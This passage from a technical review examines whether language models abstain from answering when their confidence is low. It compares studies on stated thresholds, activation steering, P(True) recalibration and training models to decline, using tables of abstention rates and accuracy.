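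Asking a model the same question repeatedly also provides less independent evidence than it seems to. If the model answers directly, in a single token, and the researcher samples at a temperature of 1, the share of samples giving an answer is an estimate of that token's probability. A model that gives "Leeds" a probability of 0.3 will answer "Leeds" in about 30% of samples, so agreement between the two numbers confirms only that the sampling worked. Repetition adds more when the answer has many phrasings or follows a line of reasoning, because the logprobs of one reply then leave out most of the alternatives.

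A better test is to change something that should not affect the answer, such as the wording of the question or the order of the options, as Moon did. If the answer changes, the model was probably guessing. If the answer stays the same, it may still be a guess, because models favour some answers over others, as BERT-base did when naming languages.

Replacing the subject of a question can show whether a model favours one answer regardless of the subject. Suppose a model gives "English" a probability of 0.9 as the language a little-known politician spoke. If it still answers "English" at about 0.9 when the researcher substitutes several invented names from the same country, the answer came from the country or a general tendency to answer "English", not from the name. That doesn't make it a guess in the sense used here, since most politicians from that country may well speak English. But if the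 model gives the same answer for countries where few people speak English, its high probability is not a sign of knowledge.

The most direct test of a threshold uses questions about invented people. No model can know the birthday of someone who doesn't exist, so any date it gives is at best a guess, and the threshold should flag it. Researchers can calculate the share flagged without an answer key. To find how often the threshold flags real knowledge, they also need well-known facts that the model gets right across many wordings of the question. Suppose a threshold flags 160 of 200 invented birthdays and 10 of 200 familiar facts. It catches 80% of the invented answers, with a false alarm rate of 5%.

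The invented names have to be believable. If they look odd, the model may decline, or its probabilities may be lower than they would be for a real but obscure person, and the threshold will look better than it is. If a name is too close to a famous one, the model may confidently give the famous person's birthday, which is closer to a mistaken belief than to a guess. Answers about well-known people are also easier to recognize as knowledge than answers about moderately obscure ones. A threshold that works well for invented and famous people could still do badly on questions about moderately obscure people, where users need it most.

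## Whether models decline when their own confidence is low

A developer who can't get log probabilities from a model can still see whether it declines. If models declined exactly when their confidence was low, declining would indicate low confidence, and developers could set a threshold by stating it in the prompt. Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether models do this. In one, confidence was the main influence on when four models declined. In the other, twelve small open models declined far more often when the prompt offered them the words "I abstain", but they hardly responded to the stated threshold.

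### Four models with an option to decline

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Princeton turned SimpleQA into a multiple-choice test with four options. Their experiment had four phases:

1. Each model had to choose an option, so the researchers could measure its confidence before it had any chance to decline.
2. They added a fifth option for declining.
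3. They altered one model's internal activations to see whether it would decline more or less often.
4. They told the models to decline below a stated confidence, which they varied from 0% to 100%.

The models were GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. The researchers also tried Llama 3.1 70B but left it out because it declined only 4% of the questions in phase 2, so the results come from models that decline fairly readily.

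The token probabilities were much too high, so the researchers corrected them with temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same number. They used 4.1 for GPT-4o and 29.3 for DeepSeek, the values that gave the lowest ECE on 1,000 separate questions. If a model gives one option 1,000 times the probability of another, dividing the logits by 4.1 reduces that ratio to about 5.4, and dividing them by 29.3 reduces it to about 1.3.

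They also asked each model to rate its confidence in its phase 1 answer. The table shows how well the two scores predicted whether that answer was right.

| | ECE, log probability | ECE, stated | AUROC, log probability | AUROC, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| **Gemma 3 27B** | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| **DeepSeek 671B** | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
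| **Qwen 80B** | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

The ECE columns compare a corrected score with the uncorrected stated confidences. When the researchers recalibrated the stated confidences too, their ECE fell to about 0.03 or less. The AUROC gap is more meaningful because recalibration doesn't close it.

Stated confidence was much closer to log probability at predicting which questions a model would decline in phase 2. Log probability was slightly better for GPT-4o and clearly better for DeepSeek, while stated confidence was better for Gemma and slightly better for Qwen. For all four models, both scores together predicted declining better than either alone. The models therefore seem to decline partly based on a self-assessment that is poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

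Confidence doesn't fully explain those decisions either. For Gemma, the two scores together predicted declining with an AUROC of 0.72. Gemma's internal activations just before it answered in phase 1 contained further information about which questions it would later decline. Kumaran and colleagues could not identify that information, but it did not seem to be hidden knowledge of whether the answer was right.

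### What the declined replies achieved

| | Right when forced to answer | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 63.7% | 30.0% | 13.4% | 56.6% | 69.1% |
| **Gemma 3 27B** | 55.1% | 41.6% | 31.2% | 27.2% | 57.1% |
| **DeepSeek 671B** | 67.7% | 13.8% | 4.2% | 82.0% | 76.7% |
| **Qwen 80B** | 65.8% | 40.1% | 16.1% | 43.8% | 71.4% |

The last column follows from the counts beside it. For Gemma and Qwen, the paper's text gives somewhat higher figures, 60.5% and 73.1%.

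GPT-4o declined more than half the questions, but its accuracy on those it answered rose by only about five percentage points. Compared with phase 1, it gave about 23 fewer wrong answers and about 34 fewer right answers per hundred questions. Under the scoring rule that penalizes errors, its choices score higher than answering everything only if the threshold is above about 60%, and higher than declining everything only if the threshold is below about 69%. A model can decline when its confidence is low and still gain little, because confidence imperfectly predicts which answers are wrong.

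The wording of the prompt probably contributed to the high rates. It warned that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one, and added that it was "better to be safe than sorry". A model could therefore choose the fifth option because none of the answers looked right, which isn't quite the same as "I don't know".

The researchers also estimated the confidence at which each model was equally likely to answer or decline. It was about 38% for Gemma, 68% for Qwen, 74% for DeepSeek and 77% for GPT-4o, although the coefficients they print for the simplest model fitted to GPT-4o give 56%. A declined reply from Gemma therefore suggests much lower confidence than one from DeepSeek, even with the same prompt.

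### Changing Gemma's activations

Confidence and declining could be correlated because something else affects both. To test for a causal link, Kumaran and colleagues used activation steering, which adds a fixed set of numbers to a model's internal activations while it processes a prompt. They took 25 questions on which Gemma strongly preferred its answer to declining and 25 on which the preference was weak. They used the difference between Gemma's average activations on the two groups as a "high-confidence" direction.

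They then steered Gemma on 500 other questions. It declined about 28% of them without steering, 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence, and 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence. Among the questions Gemma answered, accuracy was 53.7% with the high-confidence steering and 59.2% with the low-confidence steering.

This is good evidence that the direction affects declining, but the direction may represent more than confidence in an answer. The two groups of questions also differed in the probability Gemma gave to declining, which averaged 0.12 in one and 0.27 in the other. Steering may therefore have directly changed Gemma's tendency to decline.

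The researchers estimate that 67% of the effect came from moving probability between declining and the real answers, and 26% from a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision. But the measure behind the 67% figure includes the probability of declining itself. Gemma always gave its most probable reply, so one would expect a strong link between that measure and declining.

### Departures from the stated threshold

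In phase 4, the researchers told each model to judge its confidence silently and then answer only if that confidence was above a threshold. Otherwise it was to choose option 5, which now meant asking an all-knowing model for advice. All four models declined more often as the threshold rose.

They didn't apply it precisely, however. The researchers fitted a curve to each model's decisions:

*P*(declining) = σ((*T* − *T*₅₀)/*s*)

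*T* is the stated threshold, *T*₅₀ is the threshold at which the model declines half the time for a given confidence, and *s* measures how gradually the model switches from answering to declining. A model that followed the instruction exactly would have a *T*₅₀ equal to its confidence and an *s* close to zero. For GPT-4o, *T*₅₀ was about 1.80 × confidence − 97.6, in percentage points, and *s* was 31. The table applies each model's curve to an answer with 80% confidence.

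| | *T*₅₀ | Declines at a 50% threshold | Declines at a 90% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Exact compliance** | 80% | 0% | 100% |
| **GPT-4o** | 46% | 53% | 80% |
| **Gemma 3 27B** | 54% | 45% | 90% |
| **DeepSeek 671B** | 76% | 34% | 59% |
| **Qwen 80B** | 67% | 36% | 69% |

DeepSeek's *T*₅₀ is almost right, but the model declines to give about a third of the answers it should give at a 50% threshold. Part of this may be measurement error, because the confidence came from a separate run without an option to decline. DeepSeek's replies were also randomly sampled, unlike those of the other three models.

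A clearer failure can be seen without a confidence score. Moon points out that GPT-4o declined 47% of the questions in this experiment at a threshold of 10%. With four options, even a blind guess has a 25% chance of being right, so the model should have answered every question.

How often Gemma declined depended heavily on the prompt's wording. With the prompt written for GPT-4o, it declined fewer than 5% of the questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then generated 20 paraphrases and used the one that made Gemma decline most often at a 100% threshold. Gemma's results therefore show that it can respond to a threshold under a favourable prompt, but not that it usually does.

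### Offering the words "I abstain"

Moon studied prompt wording and the threshold separately. The 12 checkpoints from the grader audit described earlier answered open questions from TriviaQA and PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects. Every prompt included Kalai and colleagues' rule, which gives *t* points for declining, and half also included an instruction to reply with only the answer or "I abstain".

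At a 75% threshold, that line raised the average rate of declining from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it, although a stricter threshold should never make a model answer more often.

| Share declined | No line, 50% | No line, 90% | With line, 50% | With line, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Average of the 12 checkpoints** | 24% | 19% | 93% | 92% |
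| **OLMo 3 7B** | 80% | 68% | 97% | 98% |
| **Tulu 3 8B** | 8% | 3% | 82% | 78% |
| **OLMo 2 32B** | 40% | 37% | 97% | 98% |
| **Qwen3-14B** | 19% | 19% | 63% | 66% |
| **Phi-4 14B** | 17% | 14% | 38% | 41% |

The last three rows come from a smaller exploratory test of other models. Phi-4's decline rate had plenty of room to rise but rose by only about three points. This helps answer the objection that the 12 checkpoints already declined so often at 50% that their rate had little room to rise.

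Other changes of wording also had large effects. At the same 75% threshold, the 12 checkpoints declined 35% of the questions under one paraphrase of the rule and 10% under another. They declined 55% when a line permitted "I don't know" without giving a threshold. Asking for a short reply cut the rate to 9%, so the "I abstain" line probably didn't work just by making replies short.

### Testing whether decisions follow the threshold

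A model that follows the rule and declines a question at a 50% threshold must also decline it at 75% and 90%, provided its confidence stays the same. This is easy to check without knowing the model's confidence. Moon's monotonicity test counts the questions on which a model breaks this pattern.

Without the "I abstain" line, the share of such questions across five thresholds ranged from 1.4% to 40.1%, depending on the checkpoint, and averaged 13.5%. The released version of OLMo 3 7B had the highest share. Some reversals may be random, and stating a different threshold might change a model's confidence, so the share isn't exactly a failure rate.

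With the line, the share improved to between 0.2% and 7.6%, but a model can pass this test perfectly by declining everything. Doing so even follows the rule if the model's confidence is always below 50%. OLMo 3 7B could have been following the rule on 483 of 500 questions if its confidence was that low, and it was right on only 32% of them when forced to answer. However, recalibrated confidence scores for the 12 checkpoints were above 50% on an average of 46% of the questions, and 71% of those answers were right. This means the models were declining many questions that they had good reason to answer.

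In another test, the model didn't have to estimate its own chance of being correct. Moon showed each checkpoint its own answer, stated the probability that the answer was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. If the stated probability is 80%, the model should give the answer at a 50% threshold and withhold it at 90%. The score compares how much the decision changed between two thresholds when the stated probability lay between them with how much it changed when the probability lay outside them, where it shouldn't change. A model that follows the threshold exactly scores 1, and one that ignores it scores 0.

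The average score was 0.037. A low score doesn't always mean that a model ignores the rule, because a model with its thresholds in the right places also scores low if its response is gradual. Moon calculates 0.22 for one such response and 0.05 for a more gradual one. But these checkpoints also had their thresholds in the wrong places. When the stated threshold rose by 40 points, the probability at which OLMo 3 and SmolLM3 were equally likely to give or withhold the answer rose by only 7 to 31 points, and for Tulu 3 it fell. The result is harder to interpret for Tulu 3 and SmolLM3, because they also gave their own assessment of the answer about as much weight as the stated probability. OLMo 3 relied almost entirely on the stated probability and still responded weakly to the threshold.

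Success on this test didn't carry over to ordinary questions. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 and Phi-4 scored 0.31, yet their rates of declining changed little, as the table above shows. So neither a high rate of declining nor the ability to compare two numbers in a prompt is evidence that a model follows a threshold.

### Applying the threshold outside the model

A developer can apply the threshold directly instead of relying on the model to do it. Moon made the models answer every question, scored each answer with P(True), and released it only if the recalibrated score was above *t*. Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(True) in 2022. In Moon's version, the model sees the question and its answer in a new chat and chooses between "True" and "False". A second run swaps the order of the two choices to cancel any preference for one option letter.

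Raising the threshold can then only reduce the number of answers released. How well the released answers score depends on the recalibration. Moon used isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never falls as the original score rises. Moon tested each fifth of the questions with a curve fitted to the rest.

The table compares this method with the "I abstain" line. Its last column gives the difference in points per question under Kalai and colleagues' rule.

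| Threshold | Answered, line | Answered, P(True) | Right, line | Right, P(True) | Gain from P(True) (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 7% | 46% | 82% | 71% | 0.067 (0.049 to 0.082) |
| **75%** | 9% | 17% | 84% | 82% | 0.004 (−0.004 to 0.010) |
| **90%** | 8% | 4% | 81% | 89% | 0.006 (0.001 to 0.011) |

At 50%, P(True) gained almost 7 points per hundred questions by releasing many more answers. At 75%, the result is uncertain. At 90%, both methods scored within one point per hundred questions of the score for declining every question.

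These results make P(True) look better than it is, because the recalibration used labelled questions from the same two datasets as the test. When Moon fitted the curve on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA at a 75% threshold, the method released 29% of the answers. Roughly half of those were right, so it scored worse than declining everything and 0.071 points per question worse than the "I abstain" line. With the curve fitted on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, the method released few answers at 75% and did about as well as the line.

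The method failed because the same P(True) score meant a lower chance of being right on PopQA than on TriviaQA. The ranking of the answers was not the cause, since the curve never reverses the order of two scores. The method may also need a good number of labelled questions. In a separate test on OLMo 3 7B at a 75% threshold, the method scored below zero on average with 100 labelled questions and above zero with 200.

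### Training models to decline

A developer could train the model to apply the threshold itself instead of adding an external check. Moon tried this on OLMo 3 7B with 2,276 TriviaQA questions. Each training example stated a threshold of 50% or 90%. The target reply was the model's own answer if recalibrated P(True) was above the threshold, and "I don't know" if it wasn't. A later version used four thresholds. The table shows the share of test questions that each version answered and the share whose answers the P(True) rule would release.

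| Stated threshold | 30% | 50% | 60% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trained at 50% and 90%** | 17% | 31% | 4% | 1% | 0% |
| **Trained at 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%** | 64% | 27% | 19% | 5% | 0% |
| **P(True) rule** | 68% | 36% | 27% | 10% | 1% |

The model trained at two thresholds answered fewer questions at 30% than at 50%, although it should answer more at a lower threshold. Training at four thresholds corrected the order, and the model broke the monotonicity rule on only 0.1% of the questions. But it still failed a test Moon had set in advance, because its decisions at new thresholds matched the P(True) rule for a neighbouring training threshold at least as well as the rule for the threshold in the prompt. The four-threshold model also had 50% more training examples and only one training run, so the improvement may not come from the extra thresholds alone.

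How often both versions declined depended heavily on the prompt's wording. At a 75% threshold, they answered at most 5% of the questions, but they answered about 93% when the prompt also asked them to keep the reply to a few words. They had learned to decline in response to a particular prompt more than to a level of confidence.

Training the model to state its confidence worked no better on OLMo 3. Two of the three trained copies stated 29% confidence in almost every answer. Qwen2.5-7B did better in both kinds of training, though Moon ran each only once. Moon also cites Mohamadi and colleagues (2025), who found that models trained for one fixed penalty beat an external threshold when the penalty was high. Models may learn one level of caution more easily than they learn to adjust it on request.

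Terven and colleagues compared the two approaches on Qwen3-14B in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, dated October 2026. They first used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many replies and learns from their scores. A right answer earned 1 − *t*, a wrong one lost *t*, and declining earned 0, where *t* is the confidence threshold. They trained at thresholds of 60%, 75% and 90% and tested at 65% and 85%. None of their four variants produced a consistent gain.

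Their other approach left the answering model alone and trained a separate selector to predict whether an answer was right, using 8,000 graded answers. On TriviaQA, averaged over the two test thresholds, the selector beat recalibrated P(True):

| Per 100 questions | Answered | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Recalibrated P(True)** | 20.2 | 15.6 | 4.6 |
| **Trained selector** | 30.9 | 26.4 | 4.5 |

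The selector thus released about 11 more right answers per hundred questions without releasing more wrong ones. The comparison with reinforcement learning was uneven because the selector was trained on about four times as many questions. On a second dataset, NQ-Open, the selector still beat P(True) but scored worse than declining every question. Terven and colleagues had calibrated both methods on TriviaQA, so this result resembles Moon's failure on PopQA.

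### Reconciling the results

In the two main studies, Kumaran and colleagues mostly asked whether models decline the questions on which their confidence is lowest, and Moon mostly asked whether the cut-off moves when the prompt states a different threshold. A model can decline its lowest-confidence questions without moving its cut-off to match the stated threshold.

In Moon's results, the 12 checkpoints answered fewer than one question in ten when the prompt included the "I abstain" line, but over 80% of those answers were right, compared with about 47% when they had to answer everything. Choosing the same number of answers by their P(True) scores was not clearly better. The models therefore kept some of their most reliable answers, even though they did not follow the stated threshold.

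Model size probably explains part of the disagreement about thresholds. Kalai and colleagues' four frontier models declined more as the threshold *t* rose. On 200 questions from SimpleQA Verified, none of the four released models in Moon's main group declined detectably more at a threshold of 90% than at 75%. But size can't explain all of the disagreement, because Gemma 3 27B responded strongly to the threshold and Moon's two 32B models did not.

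The two studies also used different tasks and prompts. Kumaran and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, told the models to assess their confidence before deciding, and searched for a wording that worked on Gemma. Moon used open-ended questions and varied the threshold in only one wording of the rule, with and without the "I abstain" line. Testing the same models with both prompts would show how much of the difference in results comes from wording.

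When a given model with a given prompt declines to answer, that is some evidence that its confidence is low, but it doesn't show how low. Comparing how often different models decline, or how often one model declines under different prompts, can be very misleading.

### Three quantities to report

Moon recommends that evaluations with a stated scoring rule report three quantities:

- how often the model declines
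- whether its decisions respond consistently to the stated threshold
- which questions it answers, compared with those a confidence score would choose at the same coverage

The running example shows why all three are useful. As shown earlier, Policy B is the right choice at every threshold from 20% up to 90%, so a model that follows the rule should decline 50% of the questions throughout that range. A model that always declined 50 random questions would have the same rate. At a 95% threshold, the first model should decline all 100 questions, while the random one would still decline 50. At the lower thresholds, they differ in which questions they answer. Policy B gets 45 of its 50 answers right, and the random model would get 27 or 28.
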